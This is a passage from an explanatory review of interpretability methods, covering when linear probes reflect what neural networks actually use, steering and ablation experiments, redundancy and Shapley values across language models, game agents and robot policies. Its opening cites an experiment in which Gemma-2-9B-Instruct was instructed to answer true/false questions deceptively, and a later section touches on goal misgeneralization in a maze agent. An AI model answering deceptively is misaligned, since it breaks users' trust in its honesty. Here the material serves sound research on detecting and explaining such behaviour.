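A probe can also find a direction that affects a model's answers but be misleading about why it does. *Decodability is Not Causality* examined a probe for whether a factual statement is true. The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, was instructed to answer "true" or "false" deceptively. Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations flipped 18% of the answers, so the model was using this direction.

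The researchers then divided the direction into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that approximates a layer's activations h as a sum of learned directions, called features, with only a few active at a time. If feature i has direction d_i and strength f_i, then the probe's score is approximately

w · h ≈ Σ f_i (w · d_i)

The study ranked features by how closely they align with the probe (the size of w · d_i) and, separately, by how much a tiny change in their strength would shift the model's answer (the gradient). Only two features appeared in the top 16 of both rankings. The researchers removed different sets of 16 features, out of 16,384, and recorded the effects on the answers and the probe.

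| Features removed | Answers that flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by both alignment and strength | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the set of features that lined up best with the probe changed the probe's score over three times as much as removing the set that ranked high in both lists, but it flipped only half as many answers. The probe-aligned set accounted for 13.9% of the size of the activations, compared with 5.7% for the other set, so a smaller edit doesn't explain why it flipped fewer answers. The first row shows that information from a probe can still help find influential features if the researcher also considers how strongly each feature is active.

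Even the influential "truth" features may not distinguish true statements from false ones. Removing the 16 features that ranked high in both lists changed 86 of 800 answers from "true" to "false" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy did not improve. These features seem instead to push the model toward saying "true".

### Comparing 32 language models

If networks generally used what probes find, one might expect models with more accurate probes to perform better on tasks that need the information. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, tested this for grammar in 32 language models. They trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from activations, then checked how often each model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence, such as "the cats sleep", than to a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "the cats sleeps".

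Over the whole test, probe accuracy accounted for at most 5% of the variation in the models' grammar scores, and the relationship was not statistically significant for any of the three types of probe. In some of the harder tests, the researchers checked whether the probe found the specific link a model would plausibly need, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe's success matched the model's success on the sentence pair in only 40 to 60% of cases.

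Probe accuracy correlated significantly with grammar test scores for only one of 13 types of grammatical rule, the agreement between words like "herself" and the words they refer to. But Agarwal and colleagues also trained a control probe to recover similarities between words that do not depend on sentence structure, and its accuracy correlated strongly with scores on a different grammar test, for irregular word forms. An isolated correlation between a probe's accuracy and task scores is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the information the probe decodes.

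The lack of a correlation is also weak evidence that the models don't use the structure the probes recover, because the study did not edit activations. Every model might depend on that structure, and their scores might differ for another reason, such as how well they handle rare words. The results do show that a probe's accuracy is a poor substitute for testing the behavior directly.

### Decoded plans that do change actions

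Two studies of agents that play Sokoban give examples of positive evidence that an agent uses a decoded variable. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so planning helps.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays a box-pushing game without a built-in model of it. The agent's network has a group of activations for each square of the board. Linear probes on these activations predicted whether and from which direction the agent would next step onto a square, and whether and in which direction it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than similar probes given the board itself, so most of their success did not come from computing the answer from the positions of the pieces.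 Together, the predictions often traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

The researchers then designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. Each probe has a vector of weights for each possible answer. The researchers added the vector for "never" to the activations on squares along the short route, and the vector for the direction the agent would need at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99% of attempts, compared with 28 to 34% when they added random vectors of similar size. Edits meant to reroute a box succeeded in 56 to 81% of attempts with the probes' vectors and 4 to 32% with random ones.

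The comparison with random vectors is needed because almost any disturbance that blocks the usual route may sometimes send the agent down the other one. Without it, a 30% success rate might look like evidence that the agent was following an edited plan.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited a similar agent on harder levels. They scored the probes with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalizes missed cases and false alarms, and counted how often an edit changed the agent's action as intended.

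| Variable | Probe's F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86 | 49% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72 | 7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74 | 5.5% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was slightly more accurate than the probe for the agent's direction, yet editing either variable had little effect. Editing a box's direction had a much larger effect, even though its probe was only moderately better. The 49% success rate for these edits understates the variable's influence, because edits often failed when the new push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the rate was 83%.

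The two studies' results for the agent's own direction appear to conflict. Bush and colleagues could reroute the agent almost every time by editing this variable, but they changed many squares at once in simple levels. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the current square and suspect that the others still contained the old plan. The low figures in the table may therefore reflect incomplete edits as well as variables that the agent does not use.

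### Information that is available and information that is used

When a probe and a controlled intervention give conflicting results about whether an agent uses a variable, the intervention should be trusted more, because a probe can be just as accurate when the variable has no effect on the action. This holds only if a positive control shows that the procedure can change the action, the researchers compare it with random edits of the same size, and later layers can still respond to the change. The result also applies only to the representation they edited. The robot experiments support the claim that the decoded direction has almost no influence on the turn, but not the broader claim that the rotation has no influence.

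Despite the intervention's result, the probe still shows that the information is available, which helps in deciding how to fix a failure. Information about large rotations reached the robots' decision states, so fine-tuning could aim to make the policy act on it. But Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA store earlier camera frames at a much lower resolution than the current one, and when Zlotnikov and colleagues reduced the previous frame's resolution to match, the probes' response to small movements fell by at least half. A policy can't learn to use information that its memory has discarded, so they gave Uni-NaVid a sharper copy of the previous frame to address this failure.

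## Failed edits that do not show a variable is unused

The toy agent had several equally accurate probes, and editing along some of their directions did not change its action. Such an edit can fail even when only one probe reads the variable exactly. An edit has to change the activations the way a change in the variable would, but a probe's weights only describe how to read the variable from the activations.

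### Reading directions and writing directions

Two activations are enough to show the difference. Let v be the variable and let n be noise that is independent of v and averages zero:

- h1 = v + n
- h2 = n

A probe with weights (1, −1) computes h1 − h2, which equals v exactly. Suppose the agent's next layer computes h1 + h2, which equals v + 2n. This sum is a noisy measure of v, but it depends on v. If v itself rises by 1, h1 rises by 1 and h2 stays the same, so the sum rises by 1.

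Adding 0.5 to h1 and subtracting 0.5 from h2 raises the probe's reading by 1 but does not change the sum. A stronger edit in the same direction fails for the same reason. So does erasing the direction, which replaces both activations with their average, v/2 + n. The probe then reads 0 on every input, but the sum is still v + 2n.

The covariance of each activation with v gives a direction that works for editing. Cov(h1, v) equals the variance of v, because n is independent of v, and Cov(h2, v) is 0. Dividing both by the variance of v gives (1, 0). Adding this vector raises h1 by 1, so the probe's reading and the sum both rise by 1, just as they do when v itself rises by 1. This writing direction differs from the probe's weights (1, −1), which are a reading direction.

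Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues explained this distinction for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2014). In their version, one channel picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first, so it gives both channels equally large weights although only one contains the signal. They call the weights w an extraction filter and the writing direction a an activation pattern. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations h, then

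a = Σw / Var(w · h)

In the two-number example, Σw is (Var(v), 0) and w · h is v, so a is again (1, 0).

An activation pattern is still correlational. If the noise n tended to be high whenever the variable v was high, h2 would also covary with v, and an edit along the pattern would change n as well as v.

### Probe directions that fail in language models

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested probe directions in a case where they knew a working direction existed. Earlier research had found that the language model Llama-2-7B has a direction for a person's birth year that affects its answers. They gave the model prompts that ended "was born in 19" and calculated the average decade implied by its probabilities for the next digit. They then copied the activations' component along a candidate direction from a run on one person into a run on another. If the direction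 worked, the predicted decade would move toward the first person's birth decade.

Without an edit, the average squared error was 13.7. Editing along an ordinary least-squares probe left it at 13.7, although this probe fitted the birth years more closely than any other direction tested. Editing along a ridge probe, which is fitted with a penalty on large weights, reduced the error to 7.1. Editing along a direction trained on the results of the edits reduced it to 6.4.

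The penalty helps because an ordinary probe can put large weights on directions in which the activations barely vary. Along each principal axis of the activations, the probe's weight is

weight = c / (s + r)

where c is the axis's covariance with the variable, s is the variance of the activations along it, and r depends on the strength of the penalty. For an ordinary probe, r is 0. An axis with c = 1 and s = 4 then gets a weight of 0.25, while an axis with a chance covariance of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0001 gets a weight of 1. With r = 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.0001.

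More data would not always solve this problem. Emneby and colleagues found the same failure in a small transformer even after fitting the probe to every possible input sequence of up to eight symbols. The ordinary probe's directions were almost perpendicular to the directions that produced successful edits. The ridge results are a best case because the researchers chose the penalty that gave the most successful edits, and stronger penalties made the edits worse.

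For a yes-or-no variable, the covariance direction is the difference between the average activations for "yes" and "no". *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared this mean difference with probe directions in three language models, setting the strength of each edit so that all had the same effect on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the models' preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe direction worked about as well as the mean difference.

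Steering along the mean difference can also fail. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when its instructions conflicted. The mean difference separated the cases best, but steering along it had a success rate of only 0.156 and caused refusals and repetition. The average of four probes, each fitted to a different conflict, reached 0.530. No method of choosing a direction guarantees that an edit will work, so an edit that has no effect may have used the wrong direction.

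### Task progress in a robot policy

Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for a measure of progress inside π0.5, one of the robot policies tested in *Encoded but Not in Control*. They used a version fine-tuned on ten simulated tasks, such as putting a fruit on a plate. Their variable is the fraction of the task's duration that remains, which falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end. They distinguish three properties:

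- Weak decodability: a linear probe predicts the variable on new data similar to its training data.
- Strong decodability: the same probe, without refitting, gives the correct value after a researcher changes the inputs that determine the variable.
- Steerability: shifting the activations until the probe reads a new value makes the policy act as it would if the variable really had that value.

Progress was weakly decodable, since a probe on the first layer of the policy's language model accounted for 95% of the variation in progress (R² = 0.95). To test strong decodability, the researchers changed the object named in the instruction, for example from a pear to an apple, but kept the camera images and the robot's position the same. The probe's output hardly changed, although the robot had made no progress on the new task.

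Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the probe should track the task the robot was given or the one it is doing. In a separate test with the fruit task, the researchers changed the fruit named in the instruction in ten episodes, and the robot reached for the original fruit every time. If the policy represents progress on what the robot is doing, the probe's reading should not change much when the instruction changes.

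Bhardwaj and colleagues also trained a probe on the eleventh layer using examples with changed instructions, which they labeled as showing no progress. This probe did respond to the instruction, but its R² on ordinary data was only 0.33. The training taught it to separate original instructions from changed ones, so its response is better evidence that the layer encodes the instruction than that the policy tracks progress on the requested task.

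To test steerability, they edited the first layer along the weights w of its probe:

h′ = h + (new reading − old reading) · w / ‖w‖²

This is the same kind of edit as adding 0.5 to h1 and subtracting 0.5 from h2. The researchers tried to advance the robot's progress by a fifth of the task, but its actions after the edit remained far from those at the later point in the demonstration. They concluded that progress is not steerable, and that there is a gap between what the policy represents and what it acts on.

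However, each of the 18 layers had its own probe, and after the edit, the probes beyond the first layer showed no change in progress. This suggests that the new value never reached the later layers. The experiment doesn't show what the policy would have done if the edit had changed progress throughout the network, so it can't show that progress is unused.

The edit may have failed because the probe's weights give a direction that can be used to read progress but that later layers do not respond to, or because later layers recompute progress from the images. The probe also read an average over all token positions, so its success does not show which positions pass progress on. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe the negative result as narrow because they tested only one direction, at one layer and one strength.

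The probe can be useful even if its direction cannot steer the robot. The researchers built a failure detector that raises an alarm when the predicted progress falls behind schedule. It distinguished normal episodes from ones with disturbed camera images better than two detectors trained on examples of other disturbances.

### Other ways to miss an effect

An agent may encode a variable nonlinearly. Suppose h1 and h2 are each 1 or −1, and the agent turns left if they have the same sign and right if they differ. Adding 2 to h1 changes a right turn to a left turn when h1 = −1 and h2 = 1, but changes a left turn to a right turn when both are −1. If all four combinations are equally common, the average effect is zero, even though half the actions change. Even the better-controlled null result for the person-following robots does not rule out a nonlinear code, as Zlotnikov and colleagues acknowledge.

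An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong layer. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) changed the language in which two small models wrote. The edits worked well in late layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, but in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct they worked across early and middle layers. A researcher who tested both models only at the layers where edits work in one could wrongly conclude that the edited direction has no effect in the other. An edit can also fail because it is made at the wrong token position. In Huang and Chang's counting network, the object tokens still held the count after the network had stopped using those tokens.

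Some edits are too small to change which action scores highest. Measuring the scores can reveal these smaller effects, but the edit still needs the right strength. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) had to tune the strength separately for each method and language model, and larger edits often made the text less coherent. Increasing the strength until the output changes doesn't solve the problem, because the change may come from damage to the network.

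Erasure can leave a copy of the variable behind. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes an experiment that removed everything a linear probe could use to predict a property from one layer of BERT. Probes could often still recover the property from later layers. The edited layer must have retained it in a nonlinear form, or other parts of the network must have supplied it again. If behavior stays the same after such an edit, the model may still be using the surviving information.

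### Complete removal and damage to other variables

An ideal edit would change all of the target variable's representation and nothing else. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) measured how close several methods come to this in BERT, an older model much smaller than current ones. BERT had to choose between a singular and a plural verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target variable was whether the subject ("boy") was singular or plural, and an ideal edit would leave intact BERT's representation of whether the nearby noun ("keys") was singular or plural.

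The researchers trained separate validation probes on data that the editing methods had not used. Completeness measures how closely the validation probe's prediction for the target variable matches the intended result, which is the opposite value for a switch and equal probabilities for an erasure. Selectivity measures how little the prediction for the other variable changes. Both range from 0 to 1. The overall score is their harmonic mean, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either one is low. The table shows results for the final layer at each method's best setting.

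| Edit | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the value, linear | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Switch the value, nonlinear | FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Erase the value, linear | INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Erase the value, linear | RLACE | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Stronger settings generally made the edits more complete but did more damage to the other variable. The nonlinear methods had the best overall scores in the first nine of BERT's twelve layers, and the linear switch was best in the last three.

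AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the difference between them comes from AlterRep switching the value where INLP erases it. Canby and colleagues point out that a singular subject has a plural counterpart, but no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. Erasure therefore produces activations that correspond to no real input. This may also make the validation probes less reliable, in which case the low completeness scores are partly due to probe error.

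An incomplete edit can make a used variable look unused because enough of the variable survives. An unselective edit can cause the opposite mistake by damaging something else that matters to the behavior. When an edit has no effect, incompleteness is therefore the greater concern. A complete edit that also disturbed other variables and still left behavior unchanged would be stronger evidence against use than a precise edit that removed only a third of the target.

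### What a convincing null result needs

A convincing null result needs a positive control that resembles the edit under test. Copying an entire layer from another run shows that the procedure can change the action, but this control would succeed even if the researcher had chosen a useless direction for the main edit. A stricter control is an edit of similar size along a single direction at the same layer that does change the output. Emneby and colleagues had such a control, using a direction they trained on the results of edits, so they could attribute the ordinary probe's failure to the probe.

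If the control fails, the experiment supports no conclusion about use. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tried steering language models during written reasoning, but the procedure failed its own checks, so they drew no causal conclusion from it. They also found that just before a model mentioned an incorrect candidate, a probe for its final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance. As a positive control, they planted an artificial answer signal in the activations, and the probe detected it at a tenth of its full strength, though the model's own signal might have a different form.

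Researchers should also check that the edit reached later layers, which a validation probe at the edited layer can't show. In the two-number example, a second probe fitted to separate data would learn the same weights, (1, −1), and detect the change in v, even though the next layer's sum stayed the same. The 18 probes on π0.5 did check later layers, and without them its null result would have looked much stronger than it was. Probes at later layers can also be wrong, so it helps to test how they respond when the variable really changes.

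Finally, the replacement activations should come from a run in which the variable has a different value, so the researcher doesn't have to guess a writing direction. In the two-number example, copying both activations from a run with the same n and a higher v would change the sum by the right amount.

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) uses such runs to separate three variables in a robot policy: where each object is, which object the instruction names, and where the robot should reach. Suppose a mug is on the left, a bowl is on the right, and the instruction names the mug. The robot should then reach left. The table shows where it should reach after a patch copies just one of these variables from another run.

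| Run that supplies the activations | Patch carries the layout | Patch carries the requested object | Patch carries the target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same layout, asks for the bowl | left | right | right |
| Objects swapped, asks for the mug | right | left | right |
| Objects swapped, asks for the bowl | right | right | left |

For each variable, there is one row in which a patch that carries it should leave the action unchanged, so we can conclude little from a null result in a single comparison. A patch that carries none of the variables should give "left" in all three rows. The table cannot distinguish a patch that carries both the layout and the requested object from one that carries the target location.

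Matched runs can also supply a direction for steering. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) gives a robot policy the same picture with two instructions, one requesting object A and the other object B. Under each instruction, the researchers subtract object B's activations from object A's. They then take half the difference between the two results. Everything that stays the same under both instructions cancels out, which leaves what the instruction adds to the requested object's activations.

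Task progress is harder to isolate this way because early and late moments in a task also differ in the robot's position and the camera images. Copying all the activations from one moment to the other could therefore change the action for many reasons. A better test of π0.5 would pair moments with similar scenes and arm positions but different amounts of work left. Suppose the copied activations changed the later progress readings as expected but did not change the action, while a positive control did. That would be evidence that the policy makes little use of the progress represented there, although another component could still supply the same information.

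## Redundant components and ablations without effect

An edit can have the right direction and strength and reach the later layers, yet leave the action unchanged because another component supplies the same information. In the toy agent, zeroing h1 or h2 alone had no effect for this reason, but zeroing both sent the agent the wrong way.

### Effects with more than one sufficient cause

Philosophers illustrate the problem with two shooters who fire at the same moment, when either bullet alone would kill the victim. A simple counterfactual test counts something as a cause only if the effect would not have happened without it. By this test neither shot caused the death, because the victim would still have died if only one shooter had fired. Yet the victim would have lived if nobody had fired. Neither shot was necessary for the death, but a shot can be a cause without being necessary. An effect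 is overdetermined when it has several causes and each is sufficient alone.

In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because most of its causal methods change one component at a time and look for a change in the output. Mueller distinguishes overdetermination from preemption, in which one cause keeps another from having its effect. If two people throw rocks at a bottle, the rock that arrives second doesn't break it, but would have if the first had missed. Similarly, some network components contribute more after another component is ablated. Overdetermination doesn't require this increase, since h2 has the same value whether or not h1 is intact.

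Recording a probability instead of an action does not always reveal the redundancy. Suppose h1 and h2 each add 6 to a total that starts at −3, and a logistic function turns the total into the probability of going left. The intact agent has a total of 9 and goes left with probability 99.99%. Zeroing one unit lowers the total to 3 and the probability to 95%, while zeroing both lowers the total to −3 and the probability to 5%. Zeroing each unit lowers the total by 6, so a researcher who recorded the total would find both units with single ablations. Mueller thinks that contributions in networks usually add up this way and noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model.

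Theories of actual causation, which are theories of what caused a particular event, address the shooter problem. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed testing a possible cause with its backup disabled. If the other shooter had not fired, the death would have depended on this shot, so the shot is a cause. Halpern later revised the definition so that the test can hold other events fixed only as they actually happened. Under this definition, the two shots together are the cause, and each shot is part of it.

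Both versions give a sensible answer for the toy agent when the cheese is on the left. The action depends on h1 when h2 is held at 0, and setting both to 0 flips it. No setting of h1 and h2 makes the action depend on h3. Holding the backup off therefore distinguishes a redundant cause from an idle copy, which single ablations cannot do because ablating h1 or h3 alone does not change the action. However, this tests a damaged agent, and a standby component may do nothing until another fails, so the researcher also has to check what each component contributed in the intact run.

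Mueller recommends supplementing ablation by injecting a high activation into a component when it is inactive. Setting either h1 or h2 to 1 when the cheese is on the right sends the toy agent left, so injection finds both units without the extra computation of searching over pairs. Injecting into one unit would fail for an agent that goes left only if both units are 1, but ablating one unit would work in that case.

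### Joint ablation and Shapley values

Zeroing h1 and h2 together shows that the toy agent needs at least one of them to go left, but does not divide the credit between them. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, does this by averaging over all the orders in which a researcher could restore the units to an agent that has lost them all. Let v(S) be the agent's performance when only the components in the set S are intact. For component i out of n components, the Shapley value is

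φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where |S| is the number of components in S and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i.

With the cheese on the left, v is 1 if the agent goes left and 0 if it goes right. The three units can be restored in six orders. Restoring h1 makes the agent go left in the three orders where h1 comes before h2 and changes nothing in the other three, so its value is 1/2. The value of h2 is also 1/2, and the value of h3 is 0 because restoring it never changes the action. The three values add up to 1, the performance of the intact agent.

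A value of 1/2 does not mean that the agent loses half its performance without h1, since it loses none. It is also not the probability that h1 caused a particular turn. It is the average amount that h1 adds across versions of the agent in which various other units are missing. Agents that work quite differently can therefore have the same Shapley values:

| How the agent uses h1 and h2 | Loss from zeroing h1 | Loss from zeroing both | Shapley value of h1 | Interaction |
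|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough (toy agent) | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Each supplies half the performance | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| It needs both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | +1 |

The last column gives a measure that Fakhar and Hilgetag used, which is the joint contribution of two components minus what each contributes while the other is ablated. A negative value indicates redundancy. For the toy agent, the value is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

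### The maze network's cheese-tracking channels

Ordinary training produced redundancy in the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. They first examined the agent's behavior in about 5,000 mazes that had a fork between the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner, with the cheese outside the area where training had put it. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. A logistic regression predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of held-out mazes using the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the number of steps from the fork to the cheese. The larger any of these distances was, the less likely the agent was to go to the cheese.

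These statistics are correlational, since the walls and the cheese both varied from maze to maze, but they suggest that the agent's choice depends on where the cheese is. Oddly, straight-line distance helped predict the choice even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, although only the number of steps affects how soon the agent gets its reward.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, extended the behavioral approach to other maze agents. They trained 108 agents to seek objects of particular colors and shapes, then gave each agent a choice between two objects in new mazes. For each agent, they used its choices on some of the pairs to fit one preference score per object. In 89.73% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Behavior alone can thus show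 that an agent has consistent preferences, but not which components produce them.

When the activations of the maze network's 11 cheese-tracking channels were replaced with those from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, the network's preferred action at the fork stayed the same in 60% of mazes. Sometimes both cheese positions would require the same turn. But the other 117 channels kept their activations from the original maze, and these may have supplied the cheese's true position.

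Mini and colleagues also averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the 11 channels with 11 random ones.

| Channels replaced | Source maze has cheese in the same place | Source maze has cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The effects are in the expected order but small. The researchers describe them as somewhat weaker than they would expect if the channels carried only the cheese's position. An average over all squares may also hide large changes at a few forks, because most squares in a maze offer few real choices.

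In another set of experiments, the researchers removed the cheese from the maze and tried to steer the agent to a target square by setting a single activation in channel 55, at the grid point matching that square, to +5.5. The agent often headed toward the target. They measured this with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. In 13-by-13 mazes, this mean averaged 0.647 over all target squares when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. If every step had those probabilities, the agent would follow a ten-step path without a detour 1.3% of the time in the first case and 2.6% in the second. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit.

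That gap is evidence that the agent also locates cheese through channels that the edits missed. Real cheese affects every channel that responds to it, while the edits affect at most 11. If the agent used only those 11 channels to locate cheese, and the edits imitated real cheese well, the results should have been about the same. But the imitation may have been poor, because the researchers set only one point per channel, to a hand-tuned value. Weak edits probably don't explain the whole gap, since stronger edits to channel 55 alone still did worse than editing more channels. A cleaner test would move the cheese while holding the 11 channels at their old values. Any change in the action would then have to come through the other 117 channels, because later layers receive input only from these 128.

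### Why adding the cheese vector did nothing

Subtracting the cheese vector (the activations with cheese minus those without) made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, but adding it did not make the agent more likely to do so. In some mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent behave as if there were no cheese, although in at least one maze it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to represent "cheese at this place" rather than a general desire for cheese.

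This would explain the asymmetry. Subtracting the vector removes a signal, while adding it duplicates one that later layers may already be responding to fully. Similarly, raising h1 from 1 to 2 in the toy agent changes nothing when the cheese is on the left, because the total has already reached the threshold.

A second vector had the opposite asymmetry. It was the difference between a maze with an open path to the extreme top right and the original maze without one. Adding it drew the agent toward the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Subtraction may have had nothing to remove, because the original maze lacks the path. Mini and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits both results. If it is right, the failure of adding the first vector is weak evidence about whether the agent uses the cheese's position.

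### Later experiments on maze agents

Follow-up work to the 2023 study has mostly been small. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines the last convolutional layer of the same network, where several channels each seem to favor a direction. When channel 121 was highly active at a fork, the agent nearly always went up. In mazes like those in training, this led to the cheese, but in others it usually led to the corner. Zeroing channel 121 in 1,000 mazes with the cheese at the bottom right raised the agent's success rate from 40% to 52%. This net gain understates the channel's influence, because zeroing it helped in 15.7% of the mazes but hurt in 3.5%.

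The same project also zeroed 16 channels that had seemed the most important. In the one maze shown, this changed many action probabilities, but the agent would still have gone to the cheese. Zeroing is a poor test for some channels in this layer because their values are normally far from zero. Channel 7, for example, normally ranges from about 20 to 55.

Moving the cheese changes where this agent goes, so the cheese's position matters to the agent, and an ablation without effect does not refute that. The ablation supports only the claim that the agent could do without those 16 channels in that maze. Similarly, a series of single ablations without effect would show that no tested component is indispensable on its own, but the agent could still depend on them as a group.

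In *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024) trained a different type of network on the same maze game. Probes for cheese at one chosen position had F1 scores of nearly 100 at many layers. When the researchers removed the last convolutional layer's entire contribution, the agent could still solve its 20 test mazes, probably because a connection carries earlier results past this layer. The success rate alone would have made the layer look irrelevant, but the agent took more steps on average without it. The agent failed when they removed the contributions of all the convolutional layers.

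*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, comes closer to testing components with their backups disabled. Its agent collects colored keys and a gem in a maze. Zeroing a layer's activations at the grid points for one region made the agent avoid that region in every trial. The researchers then dropped channels from the edit one at a time and found that editing 13 of the 32 was enough for the same result. Leaving any one of these 13 unedited lowered the edit's success rate by up to 25%. A single channel could therefore still affect where the agent went when the other 12 were zeroed in that region.

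### Idle units or redundant units

When an agent performs as well after a large ablation as it did before, the removed units may have been idle, or other units may have done the same job. Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020), in *How Do You Act?*, raise both possibilities for an agent that balances a pole on a moving cart. They zeroed 29 overlapping blocks of 120 units, one block at a time, in the agent's 400-unit first layer, and the agent balanced the pole as well as before every time.

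Their design allows a stronger conclusion than they drew, which is that the layer carried redundant information. The agent's observations reach its action only through this layer, so some of its units must pass on the pole's position. The blocks together covered every unit, yet whichever block was ablated, the remaining 280 units carried enough information to balance the pole. Idle units alone therefore cannot explain the result. Ablating 30% of the second layer nearly always did serious damage, so the procedure could detect an effect.

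### Connections that cancel each other

An ablation without effect is not always evidence of a backup component. Fakhar and Hilgetag's Space Invaders network had 19 neurons and scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. The researchers silenced every neuron and cut every connection one at a time, with 512 samples for each. They then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders. Neuron 0 ranked highest, although silencing it alone had little effect.

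The explanation is that two connections have opposite effects on neuron 0, the output for "no action". An input neuron excites it, and its connection to itself suppresses it. When the researchers cut only the self-connection, neuron 0 became so active that the agent stopped acting and its score collapsed. When they also cut the connection from the input neuron, neuron 0 stayed quiet and the score recovered. Cutting only the connection from the input neuron did no harm.

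A simplified version, in which normal play scores 1 and freezing scores 0, shows how the Shapley values come about:

| Input connection | Self-connection | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | 1 |
| Intact | Cut | 0 |
| Cut | Intact | 1 |
| Cut | Cut | 1 |

With both connections cut, the score is 1. Restoring the self-connection first adds nothing, but restoring it after the input connection raises the score from 0 to 1, so its Shapley value, the average over the two orders, is 1/2. Restoring the input connection first lowers the score by 1, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is −1/2. In the real network, the input connection also had a large negative value, although cutting it alone made little difference.

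Fakhar and Hilgetag consider the ranking from multiple lesions more accurate than the one from single lesions, and it led them to a mechanism that single lesions had missed. But the network plays about as well when only neuron 0 is removed, so the neuron's top rank does not mean that normal play relies on it. The Shapley value averages over many damaged networks, including ones in which the balance between the two connections has already failed.

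### Effects that an average hides

The choice of measure can also make an important component look dispensable. Some units in image classifiers are highly selective: they respond much more to one class of image than to others. Linear probes rank these units as the most important, but *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) reports that ablating them reduced performance only slightly, and in some cases not at all. When the researchers ablated groups of units in four vision networks, selectivity combined with a unit's average activity better predicted the loss of performance.

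Overall accuracy can hide a large effect on a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), removing a unit that responds to beds barely changed a network's overall accuracy but badly damaged its recognition of scenes with beds. If a network sorts images into 100 equally common classes and an ablation cuts its accuracy on one class from 80% to 30%, overall accuracy falls by just half a percentage point. Accuracy on other classes also sometimes rises after such an ablation and makes up for the loss, as described in *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020).

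For an agent, the equivalent mistake is to average over situations where the variable makes no difference. An ablation that affects only the agent's choices at forks will have little effect on its average action in a maze made mostly of corridors. Redundancy may not be the cause of such a null result, and testing the ablation at the forks is much easier than testing combinations of components.

### The cost of testing combinations

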